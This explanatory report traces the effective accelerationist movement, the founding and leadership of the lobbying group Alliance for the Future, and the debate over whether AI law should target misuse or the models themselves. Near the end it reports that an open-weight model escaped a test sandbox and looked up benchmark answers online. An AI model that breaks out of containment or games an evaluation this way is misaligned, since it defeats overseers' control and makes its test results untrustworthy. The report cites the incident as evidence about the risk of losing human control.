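# Alliance for the Future and the effective accelerationist turn to Washington lobbying

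## What is effective accelerationism, and what was it reacting to?

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is an online movement whose members want to speed up technological progress, especially in AI, and oppose attempts to restrain it. It began among a few anonymous Twitter accounts in 2022 and won over well-known technology investors in 2023. It gained a presence in Washington in March 2024 with the launch of Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a small advocacy nonprofit that opposes restrictions on AI development. One of the movement's founders, Guillaume Verdon, who posted online as "Based Beff Jezos", sits on AFTF's board. He is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before starting an AI hardware company, Extropic.

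The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. EA donors have funded much research and advocacy on AI safety, the effort to reduce severe harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it.

### Origins on Twitter

In a live audio discussion in March 2023, informally transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the founders described how the movement began. Verdon and a second anonymous account, bayeslord, had been talking in similar audio rooms at three or four in the morning, to perhaps 20 people at most. They bonded over mocking EA and AI safety, and another user came up with the name. bayeslord called it a joke label for beliefs that many people already held, and thought that publishing only short principles had helped by giving critics so little to attack.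 Verdon announced the movement in a May 2022 tweet that he later admitted was partly a "shitpost", according to Nadia Asparouhova's history of the movement, The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

Verdon and bayeslord had real worries behind the jokes. In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon recalled that pessimism about technology was spreading fast online by early 2022. He argued that such pessimism is self-fulfilling because people who expect a worse future do less to build a better one. bayeslord was worried by a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how civilization might survive very dangerous technologies. bayeslord took it to recommend world government and constant surveillance, but admitted this was a very loose paraphrase. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a leading EA donor, was also gaining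 political influence, and bayeslord began to fear that controls on technology could arrive quickly.

All this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So e/acc started as a quarrel within the technology world about philosophy and temperament, and began fighting specific policies only in 2023.

### The argument from physics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the doctrine on July 10 of that year as a list of short points. They start from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist at MIT who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

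1. Futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy are exponentially more likely than other futures.
2. Living things are good at this, and more copies of them are better still, so evolution is a special case of the physical tendency.
3. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. It lets a creature spot patterns that lead it to resources.
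4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to the ones that prove useful to civilization, which makes capitalism itself a form of intelligence.
5. People who want civilization to grow should therefore protect competition and variety, and distrust central control.

The final step of their argument uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the rate at which a population's average fitness changes is proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, or dw̄/dt ∝ Var(w). If every member is alike, selection cannot change the average. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by narrowing the range of things people try. They also argue that because society is a chaotic system and officials work from simple models and partial information, attempts to steer it from the top will fail even when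 well meant.

The founders therefore aim to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations. Verdon measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use as much energy as reaches their planet from its star, as much as the whole star puts out, or as much as a galaxy does. He told Fridman he prefers this to counting happiness and suffering, as EA does, because energy is physical and hard to game. An early e/acc post that Fridman read out to him gives four goals: more energy, with nuclear fission first; more people and economic growth; artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities or better; and travel beyond Earth.

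Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and critic of both e/acc and EA, argues in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that England's theory is highly speculative and that Verdon wrongly infers what ought to happen from what does happen. The second objection seems hard to answer. A physical tendency does not oblige anyone to help it along, and if physics already favors growth, it is unclear why anyone needs to campaign for it. Verdon replies that the tendency is only statistical and that people can still raise or lower the odds. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why they should want to raise them. Fisher's theorem concerns inherited differences in reproduction, so applying it to companies and regulations is an analogy.

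The case against central control does not depend on e/acc's claims about entropy, however. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued long before e/acc that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. This more ordinary argument is the part of e/acc that bears on AI policy.

Verdon's policy views are less absolute than the slogans. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, that customers will avoid unreliable products, and that independent auditors will emerge to meet the demand for proof of reliability. He opposes heavy regulation, which he expects the largest AI companies to write for their own benefit, a problem known as regulatory capture. He wants to keep strong AI widely available through what he calls open source, or more exactly open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behavior)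 anyone can download, run and modify. He argues that no company or government can monopolize the technology if such models trail the leading companies' systems only slightly.

### Humanity's place in that future

The gravest charge against Verdon, made by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, is that he backs actions he expects would probably kill everyone and thinks the result would be good. Mowshowitz distinguished Verdon from his followers, saying surveys suggested that perhaps 15% of people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles shared this view.

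The founders' text gives the charge some support. Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They said that to reach the stars, consciousness "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates", and they compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Torres quotes Verdon as wanting to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole", which is different from minimizing the risk to human beings.

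But when Fridman asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans, Verdon said "the most likely future is one where humans augment themselves with AI". He said purely artificial minds would exist alongside these augmented people, and trade would keep the two aligned. He also said the world will end up in "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth", and that people can join in or "get left behind".

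These statements show that protecting human survival as such is not his aim. He thinks survival will probably accompany growth, but he makes no promise about what he would choose if it did not. Mowshowitz's version goes further than the statements themselves, which do not show a man who expects or wants people to die.

Fridman asked Verdon about the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favor AI systems over people. Verdon replied that people do the selecting. Companies run the models that customers find useful, much as people once bred wolves into dogs. That is a fair description of the AI market as long as humans are the customers and can switch off what they dislike. But Hendrycks is concerned with a later stage, when AI systems may not need humans, and the dog comparison does not cover that stage.

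Verdon has been inconsistent about the risk of an AGI catastrophe. Torres quotes him putting the probability at "zero or near zero", yet he told Fridman that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate it. Both founders have said they support alignment work, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering" and complained about tweets that claimed otherwise.

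### From anonymous accounts to investors

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), joined the March 2023 audio discussion. He said he was not sure whether he counted as a full member of the movement. He argued that society's trouble since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that without growth, politics turns into a fight over how to divide what there is. He asked, "Is that e/acc?" and Verdon told him he had nailed it.

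That October, Andreessen (2023) brought much of the doctrine to a far larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on his firm's website. He said he believed in accelerationism, which he defined as the deliberate propulsion of technological development, and, citing Hayek, described the market as an evolving form of intelligence. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and regulatory capture among the ideas he considered hostile. His list of "patron saints" includes @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

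Andreessen's essay omits the strangest idea in effective accelerationism, moving consciousness off biological bodies, and he insists that the machines work for us. The rest is a case for growth and free markets that an investor could endorse without any view on thermodynamics. He called it a material philosophy, not a political one, and denied being a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. It is hard to disagree with Meyer on the politics, since an essay that names statism and central planning as enemies is making political claims, and its author ran a firm that invests in technology companies.

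Other prominent figures had also taken up the cause, including Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates the label's entry into the mainstream to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within a week. Many commentators described the episode as a fight between EA and e/acc. The newsletter dismisses both philosophies as a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

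Within weeks Forbes identified Verdon as the man behind the Jezos account, chiefly by comparing recordings of his voice. He says the reporters also searched securities filings and contacted his investors, after which he confirmed his identity and disclosed what his company did. He objected that anonymity had let him criticize powerful AI companies without reprisal. Mowshowitz, who was hostile to Verdon's ideas, also condemned Forbes. By the end of December, Fortune (2023) reported, Verdon was giving interviews under his own name. This gave the movement, which had grown through pseudonymous accounts, a public spokesman.

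### What the movement opposed in 2023

By then e/acc had specific targets. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause, and they also asked for audits, certification and closer oversight. More than a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a separate statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI.

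Verdon and his allies suspected regulatory capture. The suspicion has some basis in the May statement, whose signatories included the heads of companies that strict rules might protect from smaller rivals. It fits the pause letter less well, because a pause would have stopped the leading developers first, although Musk had already incorporated a competing AI company, xAI, when the letter came out. Such a motive is hard to prove, and it doesn't settle whether the risk is real.

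The other target was the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Verdon told Fridman that it treated open-source language models as technology for the government to control, and that "everybody needs to register their GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI. This was an exaggeration. The order required companies to report to the government when they trained models above a very high threshold of computing power or acquired very large computing clusters, but hobbyists did not have to register anything. It also told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. Verdon's underlying fear, which did not depend on the exaggeration, was that added friction would discourage amateurs who might later become important researchers.

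Meanwhile, a network of policy groups was growing in Washington. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) traced much of it to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its money had reached the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist, and the Center for a New American Security, an established think tank. It also supported Rethink Priorities, which in turn funded the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Two other new groups had different backers, though the men who led them had both once organized for EA. Eric Gastfriend said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and anonymous donors from technology and finance had provided the AI Policy Institute's initial funding.

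### The legal forms of influence

These groups and the ones later created to oppose them take several legal forms. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of section 501(c) of the US tax code.

| Form | What it is | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | A research organization, usually a 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Need not publish names; gifts are tax-deductible |
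| Trade association | A body that represents companies in one industry, usually a 501(c)(6) | No limit | May take part, but not as its main activity | Need not publish names, though many list their members |
| 501(c)(4) | A nonprofit for "social welfare" | No limit | May take part, but not as its main activity | Need not publish names |
| Super PAC | A political committee that raises and spends money on elections | Not its purpose | No limit on spending, but no gifts to candidates or coordination with them | Must report names |

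Federal law generally requires people who are paid to contact officials to register publicly as lobbyists if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they spend working for a client or employer. Quarterly reports then show the issues lobbied on and roughly how much was spent. Writing articles or urging the public to call a legislator does not count as contacting officials, so a group can campaign hard on a bill with little of that work appearing in the register.

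Much of the later fighting concerns federal preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can pass a statute that cancels state rules on AI. If Congress replaces those rules with its own standards, developers have one set of rules to follow instead of up to fifty, but if it doesn't, they may have no AI-specific rules at all.

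## Who founded Alliance for the Future, and is it an accelerationist group?

Brian Chau launched Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, in March 2024 with an article on X, formerly Twitter. Chau was a former machine-learning engineer living in Washington who wrote a newsletter and hosted a podcast, both called From the New World. He also published the article in his newsletter as AFTF's manifesto, and ended it by asking for donations to the group.

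Chau became executive director. Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (2024) credits him with founding AFTF, while the podcaster Benjamin Boyce introduces him as a co-founder in *Realistic Expectations for AI with Brian Chau*. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page gives the following backgrounds for him and his colleagues.

| Person | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Chau | Executive director (since departed) | Pure mathematics, international awards in computer science, machine-learning engineering |
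| Perry Metzger | Chairman of the board | Computer scientist and consultant; founder and chief executive of an AI startup that has not disclosed its plans |
| Guillaume Verdon | Board member | A founder of e/acc; head of Extropic; founder of TensorFlow Quantum, software for combining quantum computing with machine learning |
| Jon Askonas | Board member | Assistant professor of politics at the Catholic University of America; senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank |
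| Van Lindberg | Distinguished scholar | Intellectual property lawyer who specializes in computer technology |
| Neil Siefring | Senior fellow | Former senior staffer in the House of Representatives, with more than 20 years in policy and communications |

Lindberg and Siefring joined later, on dates AFTF does not give. The others knew a good deal about building software and debating it, but their biographies mention no jobs in Congress or lobbying work. Askonas's think tank work was the closest. Siefring brought that kind of experience to the group. Lindberg's specialty suits an organization that defends open-weight models, because developers release those models under licenses.

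### Why a movement on X wanted a lobbying group

e/acc had spread well without an organization, but a loose network has trouble following a bill through Congress. Even the user who coined the movement's name, whom Verdon remembered as Zesty, had drifted away from Twitter by March 2023, as bayeslord mentioned in the discussion that diyhpl.us transcribed. A congressional aide who wants to know what is wrong with a clause needs a person to call, and that person needs a position on the clause.

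The AI safety side did have people in Washington. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from around the end of 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy, which funds much AI safety work, had funded AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had picked to look into AI. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that many people in technology disagreed with EA's view of AI but "don't have funding or organizations to make a counter-position." Politico expected accelerationists to start having influence in Washington soon.

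One scene in the article shows how an organization can lobby lawmakers in person, which an X account cannot do. At a film screening on Capitol Hill in November 2023, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, cornered Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. She urged him to restrict developers' ability to release details of their models to the public. This was the sort of rule e/acc feared, and nobody from e/acc was in the conversation. Lieu did not commit himself, and said minutes later that he was unsure AI posed threats on the scale she described.

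Hanson's remark also needs qualification, because large technology companies had employed lobbyists in Washington for years, and Meta and IBM launched a consortium to promote open-source AI in December 2023. But accelerationists lacked an organization of their own. They had reason to want one, since a company with a popular open-weight model may fight restrictions on it while accepting other rules that a smaller rival could not afford to follow.

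In the manifesto, Chau explained his decision to enter politics by quoting the investor Peter Thiel, who warned against the belief that technology has "a momentum or will of its own" and will free people whatever happens in politics. Chau thought AI was still at an early stage and that a "well-funded opposition" could stop it or reserve it for a small elite, which would make it a mistake to wait for better technology to win people over.

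This explains why AFTF is a 501(c)(4). The law limits how much a charity can lobby, and a trade association needs member companies and speaks for them. As a 501(c)(4), AFTF could lobby as much as it could afford to and present itself as the voice of "ordinary users, builders, and founders." Boyce calls it a think tank, which makes it sound more like a research body than it is.

But outsiders cannot easily tell who pays for that voice. This matters because Chau also promised, near the end of the manifesto, to seek terms "beneficial to the AI industry at large." Users and AI companies may well both oppose a rule that would take a useful product off the market, but they are less likely to agree about who should pay when the product causes harm.

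### Early work and the investigation of Chau

Much of the public record of Chau's early work consists of podcast interviews. In April 2024 he discussed his efforts to influence policy with Nathan Labenz, the host of an AI podcast, in an episode of Upstream. In *The Man in the Arena*, the writer Richard Hanania, a sympathetic interviewer who described Chau as a friend, asked him how things were going in Washington and came away a little more hopeful about the city. Chau also held gatherings in Washington called "AI Bloomers," presumably a play on "doomers," the accelerationists' term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Little about these gatherings is public. The podcasts reached people who already followed such arguments online, so they are weak evidence that AFTF had won lawmakers' attention.

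In 2024, while AFTF was campaigning against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, the AI policy newsletter Transformer examined Chau's past statements. *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* reports that he repeatedly called the United States a "Black Supremacist country" and wrote that a large subset of young women were "literally undateable." According to the article, he also falsely called George Floyd, the Black man whose murder by a police officer set off protests in 2020, a "domestic abuser." Chau did not respond to the newsletter's request for comment.

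Transformer was not a neutral party in AFTF's quarrel with EA, because its founder, Shakeel Hashim, had been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations. That is a good reason to be careful with the article's account of AFTF's politics, but little reason to doubt the quotations, which come from Chau's own posts and podcast.

Chau made the remark about Floyd in a post on regulating deepfakes, so his commentary on AI and on race overlapped, but the posts have no bearing on whether AFTF was right about AI policy. Chau had told Politico the week after the launch that he expected a broad political coalition for AI, because legislators on both the left and right could see its benefits for their constituents. His posts left him poorly placed, as director, to recruit the left half of that coalition. By then he had gained some standing among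 established policy people, including an endorsement from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Transformer added that nothing suggested Thierer had known about the remarks.

### Chau's departure

Chau has since left AFTF. By March 2026, its team page listed him under "Alumni" without giving a date or reason for his departure.

The best evidence suggests that Chau had left AFTF by the middle of 2025. On May 28 of that year, Alliance for the Future (2025) sent Senate leaders a letter supporting federal preemption of state AI laws, and Metzger signed it as chairman. A week later, the magazine Arena published Chau's (2025) article *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* with an author note that calls him the founder of "a stealth AI startup" and doesn't mention AFTF. His earlier author note at The Federalist, a conservative magazine, called him AFTF's executive director.

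Neither document is conclusive, since chairmen often sign letters and authors do not always list every job. Starting a company would be an ordinary reason to leave, but AFTF has not said that this was his reason. There is even less basis for linking his exit to the Transformer article, which appeared the year before.

AFTF lists no successor on its team page. Metzger has his own startup, while Siefring signed a coalition letter for the group in March 2026 and wrote one of its main recent essays. So a former congressional staffer now speaks publicly for the group, in place of a newsletter writer who was comfortable on X.

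### Does the accelerationist label fit?

AFTF's policies are accelerationist in the usual sense, since the group wants AI to advance faster and opposes most proposals to restrain it. Its stated reasons are much less so, because its main statements contain none of the physics or talk of minds leaving biology behind that made e/acc distinctive.

The most obvious evidence for the label is Verdon, whom AFTF introduces on its team page as a founder of the movement. The Politico interviewer first heard of the launch from an acquaintance who called AFTF "an effective accelerationist nonprofit," and opened the published interview by noting that "Based Beff Jezos" was on the board. Transformer also described the group as closely linked to e/acc. It said Verdon was indifferent to human extinction, a harsher reading than his interview with Lex Fridman supports.

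As a board member, Verdon had some formal responsibility for what AFTF did, since nonprofit boards normally appoint the director and approve the budget. How much he exercised it is unknown. Chau ran the organization day to day, and it would be unfair to assume he shared every view of a board member. It would likewise be odd to treat Askonas as a spokesman for everyone at the Foundation for American Innovation, whose senior economist, Samuel Hammond, had defended effective altruists in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* and credited them with seeing the importance of AI early.

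Chau rejected the label when Politico asked him about it. He said that e/acc has positions on "the meaning of life" and the grand scale of humanity, whereas he was a practical person running a practical organization. He called the accelerationists interesting and said he had no ill will toward them. He also said he could support, or at least not oppose, a new law that targeted bad actors if it did negligible harm to the average user.

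This answer was convenient for someone about to ask legislators for meetings, but the manifesto largely supports it. The manifesto shares some themes with e/acc, including the damage done by stagnation, the danger of regulatory capture and the value of open-source models, but any free-market technologist could hold these views. Chau also quotes a line from Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, crediting him as a co-founder of Netscape without mentioning that he invests in technology companies. The opening Thiel quotation, which denies that technology has a will, is harder to reconcile with e/acc, whose founders wanted to follow the "will of the universe." Verdon could reply that he, too, thinks people can change the odds of growth, but someone who believed e/acc's claims about physics would be unlikely to open with that denial.

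Chau was also writing for different readers. One long passage in the manifesto is aimed at Republican offices and has little to do with the Kardashev scale. It addresses conservatives who think automation replaced meaningful work with soulless office jobs. Chau answers that the factory jobs they miss were products of new technology, and replaced deadlier work such as mining. He argues that AI will take over tax filings, compliance paperwork and call centers, and that nobody will miss this work, though many call center workers would presumably disagree.

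So does his claim that AI is the free-speech issue of the decade. He blamed government policy for political bias in AI, citing a passage from Google's paper on its Gemini models that refers to President Biden's executive order. But that passage is about the areas of expertise for which Google chose outside groups, and does not show that the order determined what the models would or would not write.

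AFTF moved further from e/acc's language after Chau. Its statement of principles, *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*, was online by March 2026. It keeps the word "acceleration" in its title, and one of its five principles is that accelerating discovery benefits humanity. But it also calls for AI "guided by human responsibility," with individual dignity "squarely at the center," and allows for "sensible guardrails" against misuse. In 2022, Verdon and bayeslord had written that e/acc had no particular allegiance to biological life, a claim that would seem out of place in AFTF's statement.

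In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring explains part of the change. Organizations skeptical of rapid AI deployment had begun to call themselves "pro-human," and he wanted to contest the term. He grants that their worries about lost jobs and weakened human agency deserve serious attention, but argues that a society is more pro-human if it adopts powerful tools and governs them well, as with the printing press and antibiotics. His main examples of AI's benefits are earlier detection of disease, especially where specialists are scarce, and tutoring for children whose families could never afford it.

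These benefits are real, but they do not answer critics' objection to Verdon. A tool that detects cancer sooner is plainly good for people, but a future system that people can no longer direct is a harder case. Siefring deals with that case mainly by expressing confidence that humans can govern what they build. The statement of principles has the same gap. It assumes that technological progress and human flourishing will go together, and does not say what should happen if they don't.

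AFTF has softened its language but not its policy on the issue it cares about most. Siefring's essay warns against a patchwork of state laws, much as Metzger's letter did in 2025. When President Trump released a national AI framework, *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* praised it in terms that could have come from the 2024 manifesto, for addressing real harms instead of "speculative or imaginary ones" and for moving the debate away from "those who fear the future."

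AFTF's allies have changed more than its policy. Siefring signed the March 2026 letter, published by Independent Women (2026), that urged Congress to adopt Trump's framework. His co-signers included officials of Americans for Prosperity and Advancing American Freedom, and the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist. These are established figures and groups on the American right, whose opposition to regulation does not rest on e/acc's theory of entropy. The list shows little sign of the left-right coalition Chau hoped for. AFTF held the same position as its co-signers on the question before Congress, and little besides Verdon's board seat and the word "acceleration" still identified it as a product of e/acc.

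## Should law target the misuse of AI or the models themselves?

AFTF wants the law to punish people who misuse AI and to leave alone those who develop and release models. Chau made most of the case in the 2024 manifesto. The fullest later version is the group's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), sent to the White House that March, when officials were gathering ideas for a national AI plan.

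AFTF argues that AI is a set of statistical methods that businesses will use everywhere, so licensing it would mean supervising the whole economy. The group thinks the law already has a better approach, which is to punish the fraudster and not the maker of the fraudster's tools. It adds that licenses protect big companies from small rivals, that open-weight models spread access to AI and limit China's influence, and that the Constitution may protect publishing a model as speech. These claims are largely independent, so a reader can reject one and accept the others.

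### AI as statistics

In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future called AI "a process, not an object," closer to equations or programming languages than to oil or shovels. Chau expected virtually every company to use it within decades. He argued that regulators would then have to go into each company and manage what software it downloaded, what formulas its staff wrote down and what emails they sent, which he called "completely infeasible."

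The technical comparison between AI and older statistical methods is sound, and Alliance for the Future's *AI as a Statistical Process* gives the details. Election forecasts, inflation forecasts and language models all use existing data to predict something new, and the newer methods descend directly from the older ones. AI is not unique in being expensive either, since a 2020 upgrade to the US government's weather forecasting system cost half a billion dollars.

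But the conclusion about supervising the economy holds only for a rule that covers all AI. Anyone who drafts a rule must first decide which models it applies to, which the corporate lawyer Finn (2026) calls the threshold question behind every AI policy. Some legislators have chosen a narrow scope. New York and California passed similar bills on transparency and catastrophic risk for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, as the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, noted in January. Laws like these would have little effect on a company that uses a small model to sort invoices.

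The slogan also conflates machine learning, a process, with a trained model, a file. Someone owns that file and can sell it or post it for anyone to download, and others can steal it. AFTF's own case for open-weight models depends on models being files that people can share.

Statisticians can also accept AFTF's premise and want more oversight. The Royal Statistical Society, the British professional body, recommends in *AI is Statistics* that the public be taught to evaluate and question AI tools. Its *Regulating AI* calls for making statistical reasoning much more central to regulators' work, because AI systems are not "static products that can be tested once and signed off." That reasoning counts against a one-time license, which AFTF would also oppose, but it supports continuing supervision, which AFTF would not want.

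AFTF's best reply is that narrow rules tend to broaden. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this worry some support when he vetoed SB 1047 and objected that it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

### Toolmakers and criminals

Chau wrote in the manifesto that if someone writes a program in C++ to commit fraud, the law punishes that person, not the inventors of C++, and that it doesn't punish a scammer's email provider either. In its 2025 submission, Alliance for the Future added that society bans drunk driving, stabbing and wire fraud, but not cars, kitchen knives or telephones. It suggested that the modern car industry might never have developed if carmakers had been liable for drunk drivers and bank robbers' getaways.

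That is probably true, but the law can hold carmakers responsible as well as drivers. Many American courts have held since the 1960s that manufacturers must allow for crashes when they design cars, even though crashing is not a car's intended use. New cars must also meet federal safety standards before they go on sale. In 2021, Congress addressed AFTF's own example when it told regulators to require technology in new cars that prevents drunk driving, though regulators missed the 2024 deadline.

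In its essay on statistics, Alliance for the Future praised existing law for assigning responsibility to both the suppliers and the users of cybersecurity software. That position is difficult to reconcile with its later advice to the White House that law "should not penalize the development or distribution of AI systems themselves." The BALANCE AI Act, which the group promotes in *Research-Level Pre-Emption for Artificial Intelligence Models*, would make users responsible for a system's outputs.

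Alliance for the Future (AFTF) tells people who fear a legal vacuum that old laws still apply to AI. In its May 2025 letter to the Senate, the group proposed keeping "existing, technology-neutral protections" in force. There is good evidence that such protections exist. Thierer, in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, cites a joint statement in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies claimed authority over automated systems. He also quotes the Massachusetts attorney general, who said in 2024 that state consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws cover AI as they cover anything else. This helps AFTF argue that a new statute may be unnecessary, but it doesn't show that developers should be exempt, because those laws bind companies as well as criminals.

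A stronger reply would be that a car has a fairly definite purpose, so a jury can decide whether its design was defective. A language model has so many uses that a clever lawyer could call almost any misuse foreseeable. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot control what strangers do to it after release. These are good reasons to limit developers' liability to serious harms that they could have prevented at reasonable cost, but weaker reasons to remove liability altogether.

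### When punishment comes too late

Punishing misuse works best on people who have something to lose and are within reach of the police. Suppose a hacker with $100,000 in savings uses a model to cause $500 million in damage. A court could order the hacker to pay in full, but the victims would recover at most 0.02% of their losses. If people died, even full payment would not undo the harm.

The hacker may also live abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cites public accounts of an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days that autumn. The attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for finding security holes, powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

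Insurance could compensate some victims, but a developer has little reason to buy it unless it might be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, therefore call insurance a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it. A law that shielded developers from liability would prevent victims from recovering money from those most able to pay.

AFTF can answer that prison deters people who have no money, and that AI also helps defenders. In its 2025 submission, it looks forward to systems that warn people when a caller claiming to be from their bank is a scammer, and to others that search large amounts of video for the police. Better evidence for defensive uses has appeared since then. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities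 in critical software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. But those defenders got their head start because Anthropic withheld the model from the public, and a law that applies only after misuse has no bearing on that decision.

AFTF's choice of comparisons is also inconsistent. Its paper *After Reconciliation* likens AI to aviation safety and nuclear research to argue for one national policy instead of fifty state policies. But the federal government certifies an airliner's design before any crash, because a crash can kill hundreds of people at once. AFTF could reply that it meant only to show the need for uniform rules, and elsewhere it blames heavy regulation for nearly halting nuclear construction. Still, people who fear an AI catastrophe would welcome regulating AI like aviation.

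### General-purpose models and approved uses

Mowshowitz argued against regulating AI by use in a 2024 post on the veto of SB 1047. A model with broad abilities can quickly take on almost any task, he argued, so telling the public which tasks are forbidden gives a government very little control, and none if the developer has released the weights. He concluded that the ability to cause a catastrophe lies in the model, and that only the developer can act in time.

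In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed that the EU's AI Act exempt foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* rejected the argument that regulators never intervene at the level of the model. It also noted that companies such as OpenAI already charge for access to their models, which makes the models products regardless of how buyers use them.

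AFTF's most detailed reply is in From the New World's *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation*, which the group also published as its own research. It concerns a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The NTIA wanted accountability at every stage of AI development, partly because developers have "privileged knowledge" of their systems and may be best placed to manage certain risks. AFTF accepted that people at different stages know different things but denied that this justifies regulating them all. It also complained that the NTIA had not shown how imposing duties on programmers who adapt models for particular tasks would prevent any of the harms it listed.

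This is a fair criticism of a sprawling proposal. AFTF then reviewed the listed harms and concluded that policy should focus "exclusively" on training data and the product that reaches users. It allowed for one possible exception, "obstacles to reliable control by humans," but set it aside in half a sentence, although loss of human control is the risk that most worries AI safety organizations.

An incident in August 2026 shows why that exception matters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox, a sealed environment for trying out software, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the escape as background. The escape was minor compared with what safety researchers fear, but it is hard to name a person who misused the model and whom the law should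 have punished.

Mowshowitz also warned opponents of SB 1047 that they might dislike the alternative. Rules about use tend to become long lists of things that every business must prevent its AI from doing, and the burden falls on small companies that never trained a model. AFTF can reply that it doesn't want such lists either, and that punishing fraud after it happens is different from making every business file paperwork beforehand. In the essay on statistics, AFTF proposed testing whether a new policy addresses a specific, measurable problem, draws on expertise in the field concerned, and fits the field's existing rules. Many lists of forbidden uses would fail these tests, and nearly any rule against a catastrophe that has not yet happened would fail too, because nobody can measure it.

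### A worked example of Chau's test

In an interview soon after the launch, Chau said he judged rules by their costs and benefits, but he gave no numbers. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million users $5, or $50 million in all. It pays for itself if it lowers the probability of some harm enough that the expected saving exceeds the cost:

cut in probability × size of harm > number of users × cost per user

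| Harm the rule might prevent | Cut in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 10 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.05 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.0005 percentage points |

Chau's caution looks sensible for a $500 million harm, because few rules could make such a harm 10 percentage points less likely, and the harm would have to be quite likely to begin with. But a very small reduction in probability is enough to justify a rule against a $100 billion harm.

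The answer then depends on how likely the larger harm was without the rule. If the chance was 1%, the rule needs to remove only a twentieth of that risk to justify its cost. If the chance was 0.01%, even a perfect rule would save an expected $10 million and cost $50 million. Two people who agree on Chau's test and the rule's cost can therefore still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they estimate that chance differently.

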